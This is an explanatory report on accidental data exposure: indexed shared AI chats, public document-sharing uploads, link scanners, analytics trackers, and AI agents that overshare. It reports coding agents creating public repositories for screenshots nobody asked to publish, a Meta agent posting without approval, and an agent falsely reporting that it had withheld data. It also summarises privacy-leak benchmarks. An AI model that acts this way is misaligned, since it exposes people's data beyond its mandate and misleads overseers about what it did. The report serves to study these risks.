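| ChatGPT, July 2025 | Created a share link, then ticked a box | "Make this chat discoverable", with "Allows it to be shown in web searches" below (Willison) | Over 4,500 in a site search (Tom's Guide); later nearly 100,000 in a researcher's collection (404 Media) | OpenAI removed the box and worked with search engines to remove the chats |
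| Grok, August 2025 | Clicked "Share" | No warning that the chat could become public (Nolan) | Over 370,000 (Nolan, following Forbes); nearly 300,000 in a Google search (BBC News) | No change reported at the time; xAI did not respond to Forbes or Fortune |
| Meta AI, 2025 | Posted a chat to the feed | "Post to feed", with an explanation that anyone could see it (Willison) | No total reported | Meta still allowed indexing in August 2025 (Nolan) |
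| Claude, September 2025 | Clicked "Share" | No warning about public exposure (Martin) | Just under 600, by Google's estimate (Martin) | The results disappeared from Google; no change to the dialog reported |
| DeepSeek, July 2026 | Chose which messages to include and created a link | "Anyone with the link" can view the chat (Okunytė) | A "considerable number", according to Konitzny | No change reported |

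In late summer 2025, search engines listed hundreds of thousands of Grok chats, while Google's estimate for Claude chats stayed below 600. xAI had published the Grok links itself, whereas Anthropic gave search engines no list of links and blocked crawling. This fits the idea that a company's help with discovery makes the largest difference to how many chats are listed. But nobody has published how many chats users shared on each service, so part of the gap may come from how often people shared chats.

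### Why the counts are poor measures of harm

None of these figures shows how many people were affected. One user may have shared twenty chats, and a single page may expose hundreds of people who never used the service. The Trial 214 dashboard would add only one result to Google's total, though it could contain data on every patient in the trial.

The figures for a single incident also depend on how and when someone counted. For Grok, one count was over 370,000 and another nearly 300,000. For ChatGPT, the researcher collected about 22 times as many chats as the site search found. Belanger (2025), in *ChatGPT users shocked to learn their chats were in Google search results*, had already relayed a warning that the early results were probably only a sample. The totals search engines display are estimates and may leave out similar pages. When Konitzny searched for DeepSeek chats, Google first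 showed only the results it ranked most relevant, and he had to request the rest.

Search results can disappear within a day, so the number of shared chats someone finds may depend on when they search. On 27 July 2026, Harrison Dupré wrote that the Claude chats were still searchable, but that afternoon Axios could no longer find them.

Many of the listed pages did no harm, because their owners wanted people to see them. Harrison Dupré thought some of the Claude apps and personal websites were meant for the public, and Anthropic's staff had written some of the prompts that Forbes saw in 2025. Nolan mentions marketers discussing whether to script Grok chats about their products so that search engines would index them. An artifact full of alarming data may be a demonstration with invented figures. Axios could not verify who had made the artifacts it saw or whether their contents were genuine.

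Serious harm is possible even when the count is small, because a single reader with bad intentions can misuse an access code or a cryptocurrency key. Search results also don't show how many people opened a page, including those who got the link from a forum or a forwarded message.

Shared pages can stay open even after the number of search results falls to zero. Nolan (2026), in *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot*, found that many of the Claude links still opened after Google had stopped listing them. Copies can also outlast the links. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats* reports that a researcher found more than 130,000 shared chats from various services on the Internet Archive.

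## Exposures at document-sharing services

People published private files by accident long before they could share a chat with an AI agent. Document-sharing sites such as Scribd host lecture notes, legal papers, work templates and other files that users upload, and let visitors read them in a browser. These sites are useful because strangers can find files there, but strangers may also be able to find a file that someone uploaded only to send to one person.

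### How an upload becomes a public record

Suppose a colleague uploads the Trial 214 summary PDF to a document-sharing site to get a link for an outside statistician. The file's visibility setting determines who can open it. On Scribd, other users can read and download an upload unless the uploader ticks a box to make it private, according to the site's guide to its privacy controls (Scribd, 2026). Only the owner and people the owner sends a secure link can open a private document.

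If the colleague leaves the file public, the site may include its full text in the site's own search, so any visitor can find the file by its contents. Some sites also use AI to write a description of each file, which adds more words that a search can match. The site can also list the file's page in its sitemap for Google and other search engines to crawl. The page can then appear in their results unless it carries a noindex instruction.

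This can happen even if the statistician never posts the link, because the site can publish the address, as xAI did with Grok chats.

### Microsoft's Docs.com in 2017

Docs.com was a free Microsoft site for publishing Word documents, spreadsheets, presentations and PDFs. In March 2017, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont pointed out on Twitter that anyone could search it. Searches for words such as "password" and "confidential" returned Social Security numbers, bank details, medical records and divorce settlements, according to an article from The Register that McNeil (2017) reposted in *FYI Docs.com users*. PCWorld found health insurance numbers and job applications within a few minutes. A reporter for The Independent found passport scans and visa forms without signing in (*Microsoft's file storage site lets anyone access users' sensitive personal details*).

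Microsoft offered these visibility levels:

| Level | Who could open the file | In search engines? |
|---|---|---|
| Public (the default) | Anyone | Yes |
| Limited | Anyone with a direct link | No |
| Organization (work and school accounts only) | People who signed in with an account from the same organisation | No |

Microsoft's descriptions of these levels were clear, but users could easily miss them. PCWorld found that uploaders had to scroll far down a column to reach the visibility setting, while the Save button was in view from the start. Microsoft added a warning that appeared after the user clicked Save, but PCWorld expected many people to click a second time without reading it. Users also had some reason to assume their files were private, because Microsoft's online versions of Word and Excel kept new files private, according to a ZDNet report that readers quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft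 Yanks Docs.com Search After Complaints of Exposed Sensitive Files*.

Microsoft removed the search bar from its Docs site late on Saturday 25 March. It was back by Monday, and ZDNet noted that Microsoft hadn't explained why. That day, iTnews' *Microsoft's Docs site still leaking sensitive info* reported that searches still brought up credit card statements and security clearance forms.

Removing the search bar could not have closed the exposure, because Google, Yahoo and Bing had all indexed documents from Docs.com, according to SC Media's *Microsoft Docs doxes users*. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft pulls search from Docs.com after private files were shared publicly* (2017) adds that copies remained in the caches of Google and Bing, where people could read them without visiting the site. An owner who set a file to private therefore had to wait for the search engines to discard their copies, or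 ask them to.

Microsoft first responded by telling people to review their settings. Docs.com later began to check uploads for confidential information. According to a Petri writer who had used the site since 2015, it also switched some old public documents to private. Their owners had to confirm that a file was safe and upload it again before others could see it.

Microsoft closed Docs.com on 15 December 2017. eWeek's *Microsoft to Retire Docs.com Office File Sharing Site on Dec. 15* (2017) mentions the March scare, but Microsoft's stated reason was that it had bought LinkedIn, which owned a similar service, SlideShare. Users could have their files copied to OneDrive, Microsoft's storage service, and old links redirected there until 15 May 2018. The copies kept their old visibility settings. When Petri's writer moved 36 documents to a business account, anyone could still open the public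 ones. A file published by mistake could therefore stay public after the site closed, unless the organisation blocked outside sharing on OneDrive.

The Register wrote that thousands of people had exposed private information but didn't explain how it arrived at that number. The reporters' quick searches are good evidence that such files were easy to find, but not a reliable measure of how common they were.

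### Cyjax's investigation in 2025

Much the same kinds of files were still turning up eight years later. *An exploration of information exposure on document sharing platforms* (2025) describes what Cyjax, a threat intelligence company, found in mid-August of that year. The business documents included non-disclosure agreements, job offers, internal procedures and training material, many of them marked confidential. Cyjax also found law-enforcement files, medical reports, injury claims and university exam answers. Individuals had uploaded bills and emails that showed their names, addresses and account numbers. A few had uploaded passwords or backup codes for two-step logins, probably because they thought the site was private storage.

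Cyjax thinks employees uploaded many of the company files. In several cases, the uploader's username matched an employee of the company that apparently owned the document, which Cyjax confirmed through LinkedIn. It also found CVs that someone in a human resources department had probably uploaded. The job applicants, like the patients in Trial 214, would have had no say in whether their information was uploaded.

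Cyjax opened an account on one site and uploaded a document to find out how quickly a file becomes public. With the visibility set to public, the default, the file appeared in search results after 30 minutes. It also appeared on Google, which Cyjax took to mean that the site had added the file's address to its sitemap. When Cyjax deleted the file, it disappeared from searches immediately.

That last result is encouraging, but Cyjax doesn't say whether it applies to Google or only to the site's own search. A site can easily remove a file from its own index, but Google may keep listing a deleted page for some time, and other people may have copied the file by then. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), a study of a large collection of web images for training AI, traced a military document with a Social Security number to a social media account under the same name. The image was also on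 a second hosting site, so deleting the original post would not have removed it from the web.

One of the sites used AI to write descriptions of its files. Cyjax gives the example of a document marked "proprietary & confidential", which the site published alongside an AI-written description saying that it contained sensitive information not meant for unauthorised people. This description probably made little difference to searchers, because the site's search also covered the text of the files, and the document already contained the word "confidential". A description would matter more for a file that is hard to search, such as a spreadsheet with coded column names.

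Cyjax sells monitoring for this kind of exposure, so it benefits if customers worry about it. It doesn't name the sites it searched, apart from AnonFiles, a file host that closed in 2023, and it doesn't report how many documents it examined or what share were sensitive. The 30-minute figure comes from one test on one site. The report shows that these exposures still happen and that at least one site still had a public default, but it doesn't show how often people make the mistake.

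### Recent cases at named services

More is known about Scribd. In *Data Leaks Through Public Digital Document Libraries*, Rahim, Mohamad and Kamaruddin (2024) searched the site by keyword and found identity numbers, passports, birth certificates and phone numbers. TechTRP's *Think Twice Before Uploading Documents With Personal Data* (2025) reports scanned Malaysian identity cards and medical records there. Neither the abstract of the first nor the text of the second gives a count. Scribd forbids users to upload other people's personal information without permission, and says it looks for violations with automated tools, user reports and human reviewers.

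*Analysis of Personal Data Exposure in Thailand* (Sivakorn, Malaivongs and Rujiratanapat, 2026) reports more than 1.2 million Thai national identity numbers collected through search engines over three months. Most of them (58.8%) were on government websites rather than document-sharing services. Local offices sometimes publish lists of welfare recipients or school registrants for transparency. Over 90% of the numbers appeared at only one web address each, so deleting one file would often remove a person's number from public view, provided nobody had copied it.

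In a more disputed case in April 2026, a researcher reported that Google had indexed files that customers and freelancers had sent each other through Fiverr, a marketplace for freelance work. Hackread's *Sensitive Fiverr Data Possibly Exposed in Google Search* mentions tax forms, driving licences and work contracts. The news site Cybernews confirmed the exposure, and Privacy Guides' *Fiverr Exposes Private Information of its Users Publicly on Google Search Results* (2026) quotes one of its researchers, who blamed links that were "publicly accessible and indexable".

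Fiverr denied that this was a security incident and said users had shared the files voluntarily in the course of business, according to BeyondMachines' *Fiverr Denies Data Leak Allegations Following Reports of Exposed Cloud Storage*. Anthropic defended its share links in a similar way, but the defence is weaker for Fiverr. A Claude user clicked a button to make a public link, whereas a Fiverr customer who sends a tax form to an accountant has chosen to share it only with that accountant.

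### Files that people made public themselves

Trello, a tool for organising tasks on shared boards, made new boards private by default, but many users made them public. In Sophos' *Trello exposed! Search turns up huge trove of private data*, Craig Jones, who ran the security company's cybersecurity operations, describes public boards he found through Google. One listed staff members' birth dates, ID numbers and bank accounts. A housing company's board showed which homes had broken door locks, and an Australian pub's board contained social media passwords. Jones looked for exposed boards again after news broke that the office-space company Regus had exposed performance ratings of hundreds of staff on a public board.

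Sophos suggests several reasons why boards were left public. Trello's design had changed over the years, which may have confused people. Someone may also have made a board public for a good reason and then forgotten about it, or the other members may not have realised what that meant. A public board is riskier than a single uploaded document because people keep adding to it. Someone may paste a password into a board that held only a harmless list of tasks when it was published.

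A similar mistake can happen in Google Docs, where new documents are also private by default. Malwarebytes' *Be careful what you put in “anyone with the link” Google Docs* (2026) describes how a contractor for Pageloot, a company that makes QR codes, saved login details for a test system in a document and let anyone with the link view it. A Pageloot developer later typed the company's domain into Google, and autocomplete suggested the test system's address followed by what looked like a password. Google had indexed the document. Pageloot changed the passwords and banned staff from keeping them in shared documents.

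Google doesn't automatically index documents with this setting, and Malwarebytes couldn't determine how Google found this one. Links to shared files sometimes end up in unexpected places. *You Have Been LaTeXpOsEd* (2025) examined the source files of 100,000 papers on arXiv, a public archive of scientific preprints, and found links to documents on file-sharing services. Most of the shared documents allowed editing, probably because the researchers had used them to work together.

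### Link scanners and malware scanners

People can accidentally publish private files by checking them for malware. A malware sandbox opens a suspicious file in isolation and reports what it does, and a link scanner does the same for web addresses. Many of these services make their reports public. In one case, Cyjax found that a sandbox's public report exposed files, including CVs, that someone had submitted from a Google Drive folder. Cyjax also found scanned links that contained the recipient's email address.

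Ramadan, Mannan and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Silent Spill* that email providers and companies' security filters often forward suspicious links to scanners automatically. If the Trial 214 manager emails a public share link to a colleague, the company's own filter might send it to a scanner, which might then publish it even though both people had kept the link private.

To measure how often sensitive web addresses end up in public sources, Ramadan and colleagues collected 6,094,475 addresses between January and April 2025 from three scanning services, the Wayback Machine and sites where people paste text. Their software discarded addresses that looked harmless or no longer worked, opened the rest in a browser, and searched the pages for signs of private data. It flagged 12,331 potential leaks, about 0.2% of the total. Of these, 10,234 came from the scanning services. The potential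 leaks included 26 password-reset links and 12 contracts or similar documents that were open for electronic signature.

The researchers checked samples of 12 to 34 flagged pages from eight categories and found that up to 15% of a sample were false alarms. They couldn't measure how many leaks the software had missed. When they revisited 2,000 flagged addresses after 75 days, 762 still opened without a login.

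*LeakyLinks* (2026) found a similar rate with a different method. Ali Mustafa and colleagues collected more than two million addresses from six scanning services over three weeks and visited 338,000 of them. A language model flagged over 4,000 of the visited pages as revealing sensitive personal information, about 3% of them incorrectly. Theobald (2026) reports in *When Security Becomes a Risk Factor* that the flagged pages included visa documents and travel bookings.

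The team also submitted links to decoy pages to see whether anyone was watching the public lists. Automated visitors came, and some used suspicious addresses and behaved like attackers looking for a way in. Mustafa said the team could not prove malicious intent. Still, this is better evidence of risk than a count of exposed pages, because it shows that at least some strangers open links soon after a scanner publishes them. The researchers calculated that scanners could hide the potentially sensitive links and still publish more than 99% of what they scan.

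### Whether the platforms are at fault

Cyjax concluded that "the platforms are not at fault" for exposures on document-sharing sites, because many users seem not to know that their uploads are public. It recommended that companies train their staff.

This view has some merit. A site for publishing documents has to make documents public, and Docs.com advertised itself with the words "Share your work with the world". Some Slashdot readers compared it to YouTube, where people don't expect a new video to be private. A private default also doesn't prevent every mistake, since somebody chose to open those Trello boards and Google Docs documents.

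Even when users are ignorant of the risk, the platforms bear some responsibility because they decide what users see before uploading. Cyjax suggests that the public default may be why exposure is so common on these sites. On Docs.com, Microsoft chose the public default, placed the setting where people were unlikely to see it, and provided a search bar that found passwords. Microsoft seems to have become more careful by the time it closed the site. *EOS (End of Service) about Docs.com* explains that Microsoft would not copy files to SlideShare automatically because it wanted users to decide deliberately what to publish there.

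Training staff may be the best option for Cyjax's customers, who can't redesign somebody else's website, but it doesn't help someone who uploads a medical report from home. A platform can reach both groups by asking every uploader to choose between public and private. We can't tell from these cases how many mistakes that would prevent, because nobody counted how many people used each service safely.

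### What AI search and workplace assistants can retrieve

People made most of the documented uploads in these cases, and Docs.com closed years before AI agents were in common use. The cases are still relevant because agents can store files on the same services, sometimes without a specific request from the user, and can find documents that people have shared too widely.

An AI search service retrieves web pages and has a language model write an answer from their text. It may also retrieve a shared Google Doc if a search engine has indexed it. David Konitzny, who found the DeepSeek chats in Google, measured how often this happens. His employer, Peec AI, reports from his July 2026 analysis that shared Google Docs made up 0.000217% of all addresses AI search services retrieved, or about one in 460,000.

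The services differed in how often they reused the same document. For 68.9% of the prompts that led to a shared Google Doc, the link appeared only once. Perplexity reused documents five to eight times as often as the others. For one in eight of its prompts that led to a shared Doc, the same document came up in more than half of the chats. Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above its search results, found the widest range of documents but rarely reused one. Someone who exposed a document by mistake would therefore probably never see it in an AI answer, but if it came up on Perplexity, it might come up repeatedly.

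Peec AI sells analytics on AI search, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, although a figure this small is hardly alarming. The summary doesn't give the total number of addresses, so readers can't convert the percentage into a count of documents. It also doesn't separate private documents from those their owners wanted people to read.

These figures cover AI search on the open web, not workplace assistants that search a company's internal files. A workplace assistant can typically open any file that the employee using it can open. Suppose someone shared the Trial 214 patient file with the whole company two years ago to save time. The marketing colleague has had permission to read it since then but didn't know it existed. When the colleague asks the assistant how the trial is going, it may find the file and quote from it. The mistake is the old sharing setting, because the assistant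 opened only what the colleague was allowed to read.

Companies probably have many files like this. Malwarebytes cites a scan from around 2023 in which Metomic, a security company, found sensitive information in 40.2% of about 6.5 million Google Drive files. Just over a third of the files scanned were shared with people outside the company, and 0.5%, or roughly 32,500, were fully public. Metomic sells tools for finding such files, and its customers may not be typical. The scan didn't measure how many of those files an assistant has shown to the wrong person.

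## When the agent itself publishes, uploads or shares

In most of the cases so far, a person uploaded the file or clicked "Share", but an agent with the right tools can do either itself. Suppose the Trial 214 manager writes, "Put the interim report somewhere the safety board can read it." The manager hasn't named a place, so the agent has to pick one.

### How a tool call sets the audience

Developers give the model a list of tools, describing each tool and the parameters it accepts. To use a tool, the model writes its name and a value for each parameter. Ordinary software then carries out the request and returns the result, such as the address of a new page.

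Imagine a tool called `publish_page`, which takes a title, a file and an optional `visibility` setting. The agent writes:

`publish_page(title="Trial 214 interim report", file="report.html")`

The agent left out the `visibility` setting. The tool's makers built it for blogs, so it treats a missing value as "public". The agent emailed the new address to the board, everyone could open the report, and the manager had no reason to suspect a problem. With `visibility="company"`, the page would have asked for a company login.

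The manager could have prevented this by asking for a private page, but only if the model then set the right parameter. The model could also have chosen a narrower setting unprompted, or asked the manager. The tool's makers could have made pages private by default or had the tool reject any call without a visibility setting. The drug company could have blocked public pages on its accounts. Blocking them is the most reliable protection because it doesn't depend on the model, but it covers only accounts the company controls.

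Hidden instructions in content that an agent reads can also trigger sharing, but agents share too much even when nobody is attacking them.

### Screenshots in public repositories

In September 2026, the security company Glow reported finding more than 13,000 internal images that AI agents had chosen to post in public repositories (project folders) on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. Some showed customer records and unreleased features, according to *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* (Corvin, 2026).

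Heaton (2026), in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*, explains how the screenshots became public. Developers had asked coding agents to make a change and show what it looked like before and after. The agents used GitHub's command-line program, which could add text to a pull request (a proposed code change awaiting review) but couldn't attach a picture. A person would have dragged it into a browser window, but the agents created new public repositories for the screenshots and linked to them from the private pull requests. When Glow reproduced this in a lab, the agent explained that it had to host the images elsewhere, "so I created a new public repo".

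The developers saw the comparison they had asked for and had little reason to check where the pictures were stored. Their employers were unlikely to notice either. According to Heaton, 93% of the cases were in repositories under an employee's personal username, and checks of the company's own GitHub account don't cover those. Tools that scan code for passwords also don't read text inside pictures.

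Glow counted images and companies, not the number of times agents handled screenshots safely, so its figures can't show how often this happens.

### Apps built with AI and left open

AI app builders such as Lovable and Replit turn a written description into a working web app and can also host it. Employees can use them to make an internal dashboard without knowing much about access control.

The Israeli security company Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other items built with Lovable, Replit, Base44 and Netlify, according to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026). About 5,000 of them contained sensitive corporate data. Some of the tools made apps public unless the user changed a setting.

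WIRED reported lower figures from the same research, which PPC Land's *vibe coded apps are exposing corporate and personal data* quotes as more than 5,000 apps with essentially no authentication, close to 2,000 of which appeared to expose private data. The lower figures seem safer to use until someone explains the difference. Red Access made both counts, but Axios independently verified several exposed apps. One contained details of a health company's active clinical trials in the UK, and another contained a Brazilian bank's internal financial information.

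According to the WIRED passage quoted on Slashdot, the researchers found the apps easily. The builders host many of them on their own domains, so the researchers searched Google and Bing for those domains along with other terms. People had found shared Claude chats in much the same way.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied that users choose whether an app is public and that it is "expected behavior" for public apps to be reachable. Base44 said that owners had deliberately published two of the apps. Base44 and Lovable complained that Red Access hadn't given them the addresses they needed to investigate.

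Some owners surely wanted their apps to be public. But a person who asks for a staff dashboard may assume it will have a login, and the agent may not add one. The counts don't separate apps that an agent put online itself from those whose owners clicked to publish, so they are better evidence about AI-built apps than about agents acting alone.

### A post that nobody approved

An employee at Meta asked a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer used an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent then posted its answer to the forum without the engineer's approval, which started a security incident that Meta has confirmed. The Information saw an internal incident report and messages about it.

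Someone at Meta followed an AI agent's incorrect advice and gave engineers access to company and user data that they had no permission to see. The access lasted more than two hours according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, or almost two according to Futurism's *Panic Stations*. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating, but a spokesperson said that "no user data was mishandled".

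The case shows that a workplace agent can post without approval, but none of these accounts describes sensitive data in the post itself. The exposure happened because a person acted on the advice. Requiring approval might still have helped, since the engineer would have had a chance to spot the mistake.

### The Singapore and Korea tests

The AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea tested how agents handle sensitive data in routine office tasks, with no attacker involved. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) covers the first round, which included a publishing agent that managed blog posts and files in a GitLab code repository and had to control what became public.

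Each institute ran 11 scenarios ten times on each of three unnamed models, for 660 runs. The best model handled all the data safely in 57% of Singapore's runs and 35% of Korea's. The weakest did so in 14% and 3%. These figures combine all the tasks, so they don't show how often the publishing agent handled data safely.

The second round gives more detail about publishing. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, describe 12 scenarios and a new set of three models. In four of the scenarios, the agent had to turn internal material into something for a wider audience:

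- It wrote public issues and a report about security flaws, with passwords and internal network details among its sources.
- It moved configuration files from a private repository to a public one, although the files contained deployment tokens and other secrets.
- It published a summary of a team's recent programming work, using sources that held users' personal data.
- It wrote articles for a public help centre from customer support records and an internal wiki.

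Each scenario had 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria, some for doing the task correctly and some for handling data safely. Another language model judged the runs. It checked the tool calls, so an agent got no credit for merely claiming to have removed a password. If an agent never reached a risky step, the judge marked the related criterion as not applicable. People checked a sample of the runs and agreed with the judge on 99.3% of the criteria in Singapore and 95.6% in Korea.

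Agents often did the work well but still published things they shouldn't have. In Korea's runs of the security task, the models met at least 97% of the correctness criteria, but only 10% of runs met every safety criterion. For the configuration files, between 0% and 10% of runs were fully safe, depending on the model.

This measure is strict because a single mistake makes the whole run count as unsafe. On average, runs of those two tasks met between 60.8% and 88.9% of the safety criteria. The percentages also don't distinguish a published password from a published server name, which would usually do less harm.

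In the help-centre task, one model met every correctness criterion but only 58.3% of the safety criteria. Another was equally correct and met 96.7% of the safety criteria, so an agent could write useful articles without exposing much private information. The agents tested usually recognised obvious secrets such as passwords, but were less reliable at anonymising customer details.

The agents sometimes misreported what they had done. In a refund task, one agent told a customer about the internal risk flags on the customer's account, then reported that it hadn't revealed them. The Trial 214 manager therefore shouldn't rely on an agent's assurance that a page is private.

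These four tasks test what an agent includes when asked to publish. The GitHub agents made a different mistake by creating a public page that nobody had asked for. The two institutes didn't measure how often that happens.

Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026) reports on a newer publishing test by the data security company Cyberhaven, in which agents disclosed confidential information in 87 of 100 simulated tasks across five models. Cyberhaven has a commercial interest in the problem, but its result is in line with Korea's for the security and configuration tasks.

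### The 67.9% figure for computer-use agents

A computer-use agent operates a person's apps, often by clicking and typing as the person would. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) reports that 15 such agents leaked data in 67.9% of cases on average in its benchmark, a figure that has been widely repeated.

The researchers built an imitation workspace with a messenger, a calendar, a to-do list and three other apps. Each of their 117 scenarios specifies what the agent's output must include and what it must leave out. For example, the user might ask the agent to send a colleague the office supplies from a shopping list that also contains personal items. A run counts as a leak if the message includes even one forbidden item.

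Twelve of the 15 agents leaked in more than half of the scenarios. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 13.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 98.3%, though both included the required information in most cases. GPT-5.4 leaked in only 18.8%, partly because it refused 41.9% of the tasks. It leaked in 32.4% of those it attempted.

In the main test, the agents read the apps' contents as structured text and wrote a single output. Goel and Gurevych also had two of the agents use the apps on screen. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 6 of the 14 runs in which it produced an output, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 8 of 10. These samples are small, but they suggest that the problem isn't limited to the simplified setup of the main test.

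In one of these runs, the user asked Claude Opus 4.7 to check the to-do list and send someone called Nora a status update "with the remaining". The agent sent all 12 items, including errands involving a vet and a plumber. The benchmark counts this as a serious leak. That seems a little harsh, since the request could easily mean the whole list. Still, a careful assistant would probably have left out the errand involving the vet.

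The 67.9% comes from a deliberately difficult benchmark, so it does not estimate how often agents leak in everyday use. The researchers used an automated search that favoured scenarios in which other models completed the task and leaked, and they recommend using the rates to compare agents with each other. The leaks were in messages, calendar events and notes, which usually reach particular people rather than the public. Details from long-term memory can similarly reach an email recipient.

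### What shops and search services can learn

An agent can disclose data without posting or sending anything, because the websites it uses can record what it types and clicks. Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues studied this with the browser company Brave in *SPILLage* (2026). In one of their examples, a user wants glucose test strips, and the user's emails also mention a divorce. The agent could reveal the divorce to Amazon by typing "glucose test strips for recently divorced women" into the search box, or by clicking on a product category for divorced people.

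The researchers wrote 180 shopping tasks that mixed relevant and irrelevant personal details. They ran the tasks on the live Amazon and eBay sites with two agent systems and three OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025, for 1,080 runs. Every combination of agent system and model disclosed irrelevant details.

Agents disclose data through clicks and other navigation as well as through the text they type, so filters that check only text would miss many disclosures. One study concluded that agents disclose about five times as much through their actions as through typing, but this isn't a general rule. The ratio holds for direct disclosures on Amazon by Browser-Use, one of the agent systems, running GPT-4o, which made 905 through navigation and 182 through text. On eBay, the same combination made 28 through navigation and 58 through text. Less direct hints on Amazon also came mostly from typing.

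The counts also include harmless details, such as a preference for Bluetooth. Brave's *Privacy risks of agentic oversharing on the Web* describes a more worrying example, in which Perplexity's Comet browser copied a user's conversation history into another company's search box.

Research agents that combine private files with web searches can also leak information through their queries. Suppose the Trial 214 agent searches for the drug's code name, then for liver failure at a particular dose, and then for rules on stopping a trial. Each query reveals little by itself, but someone who sees all three might guess what has happened. Researchers call this the mosaic effect.

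In *MosaicLeaks*, a study done largely at the software company ServiceNow, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) measured how often an agent's web queries reveal private information. They built 1,001 chains of questions, most of which required an agent to alternate between invented companies' documents and the web. A second model saw only the agent's web queries, in order, and tried to work out private facts. A run counted as a leak if that model got at least one fact fully or partly right.

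Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, leaked in 34.0% of runs. Training it only to answer better raised the rate to 51.8%, partly because it made more searches. Training that also penalised revealing queries cut the rate to 6.5%, and the model still solved 58.1% of chains, up from 48.7% before any training. Its queries contained company names and percentages much less often.

With a different judge, Claude Opus 4.7, and a smaller set of questions, the rates were higher (14.3% after the privacy training) but in the same order. Gurung and colleagues treat their setup as a stress test because the observer sees every query from one task. A real search company might see only some of them, mixed with other people's searches.

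### What each test measures

The tests' leak rates can't be compared directly, because the data went to different audiences.

| Test | Where the data went | Who could read it |
|---|---|---|
| Baek and colleagues, four publishing tasks | Issues, a repository, a post and help articles | The public, in the simulation |
| Baek and colleagues, other eight tasks | Emails, replies, calendars and partner channels | Particular colleagues, customers or partners |
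| Cyberhaven, in Business Quarter | Simulated corporate publications | People outside the company, in the simulation |
| Goel and Gurevych | Messages, calendar events and notes | Mostly the chosen recipients |
| Roh and colleagues | Text and clicks on shopping sites | The shop, and possibly its analytics companies |
| Gurung and colleagues | Web search queries | The search provider, or anyone else who records the queries |

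Only the publishing tasks and Cyberhaven's test measure writing to places the public could read. The shopping and search studies examine what a service can observe while an agent uses it.

### Whether instructions make agents more careful

Instructions to protect privacy had mixed results. Goel and Gurevych tried three versions on three models, and each version cut the leak rate on attempted tasks by at least 33 percentage points. The agents also included more of the required information. One version told the agent to name the recipient and decide what was appropriate for that person before writing.

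When Roh and colleagues told a shopping agent to be careful and not use irrelevant information, its disclosures rose from 59 to 86 per 100 actions, possibly because the instruction drew the model's attention to that information. They tested this on only 13 invented shoppers. Removing the irrelevant information before the agent started worked better and raised task success by up to 17.9 percentage points. In Gurung and colleagues' test, a privacy instruction reduced the small model's leak rate from 34.0% to 25.5%, mainly because the model searched the web less.

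A specific instruction about the recipient may work better than a general warning, but the studies used different models and tasks, so their results can't confirm this. None of them tested an instruction about visibility, such as a ban on creating public repositories, so we don't know whether one would have stopped agents from publishing the GitHub screenshots.

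## What analytics and advertising trackers receive

The page where a user talks to an agent can send data to other companies. Many chat services use the same trackers that online shops use to count visitors or find out which adverts led to a sale. A tracker might report the title of the page someone viewed, which on a shop's website could be "Men's running shoes" but on a chat service may summarise what the user has just told the agent.

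### How a tracker reads a chat's title and address

Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2027), in *Penny for Your Prompts*, recorded what tracking scripts did inside the browser on several chat services. For the manager of Trial 214, the sequence they describe would look like this:

1. The manager opens the chat service, and the browser loads the tracker's script along with the page.
2. The manager asks for a summary of the trial file. The service generates the title "Liver toxicity in Trial 214, interim data" and makes it the title of the page, which browsers show on the tab.
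3. The manager clicks on an older chat and later comes back. The service treats each chat as a separate page, so the script registers a new page view.
4. The script reads the page's title and address and sends both to the tracker's company.

Any script on the page can read its title through `document.title`. By default, Google Analytics sends the title in a field called `dt` and the address in a field called `dl`, so a chat service can send out its users' chat titles without anyone there having decided to. Bekos and colleagues think this is mostly what happened.

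A chat's title helps the user find the chat again, so it usually names the subject. In *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok*, Zahn gives the example of someone who asks about their salary and a suitable mortgage. The title will then mention them.

The address can also contain the user's words. Perplexity's addresses included roughly the first 30 characters of the opening question, according to LeakyLM, the website where the IMDEA researchers published their first results. You.com put the whole prompt in the address, so every tracker that read the address received the prompt. Some permalinks open without a login, including Grok's by default and those for Perplexity chats made without an account. A tracking company that receives one of these addresses can open the whole chat.

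### How a tracker links a chat to a person

A tracker usually stores a cookie, a small piece of data containing an identifier, in the user's browser. The tracker sends this identifier to its company with each event, so the company can tell that the same browser opened the liver toxicity chat on Monday and a chat about job interviews on Friday. The company then has a profile of the user, though it may not yet know the user's name.

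An email address can supply the name. A script may copy it from the sign-up form, or the chat service may attach it to the events it sends. Many services first hash the address, converting it into a fixed string of characters that doesn't look like an email address. This gives little protection from a large advertising company. As Cornelißen (2026) points out in *KI-Chats geben Gesprächsdaten an Tracker weiter*, the same address always produces the same hash, so a company that already knows the manager's address can calculate the hash and look for a match.

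A chat service's own servers can also forward events to advertising companies. An ad blocker can't stop this because it only acts on what the browser sends, and outside researchers can't observe it directly. For Claude, LeakyLM relied on a configuration file that listed eleven destinations for forwarded events, including Facebook, TikTok and LinkedIn. The file also set Facebook's tracker to leave out chat titles.

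### Session replay and embedded widgets

Some trackers collect much more than the title. Session replay software records what appears on a visitor's screen so that the site's designers can watch how people use it. On a chat page, that includes the conversation. Jazlan and colleagues found that Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn sent readable text from both the user's prompt and the reply to Microsoft Clarity, a session replay service. Clarity also received the user's name and email address because these sites displayed them on the page.

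Microsoft's own Copilot also used Clarity, but Jazlan and colleagues saw only message identifiers and message order in the Clarity data. A site can therefore use session replay without sending out the conversation. If the manager's chat service didn't mask its text and the agent displayed rows from the trial file, the recording could include patients' data.

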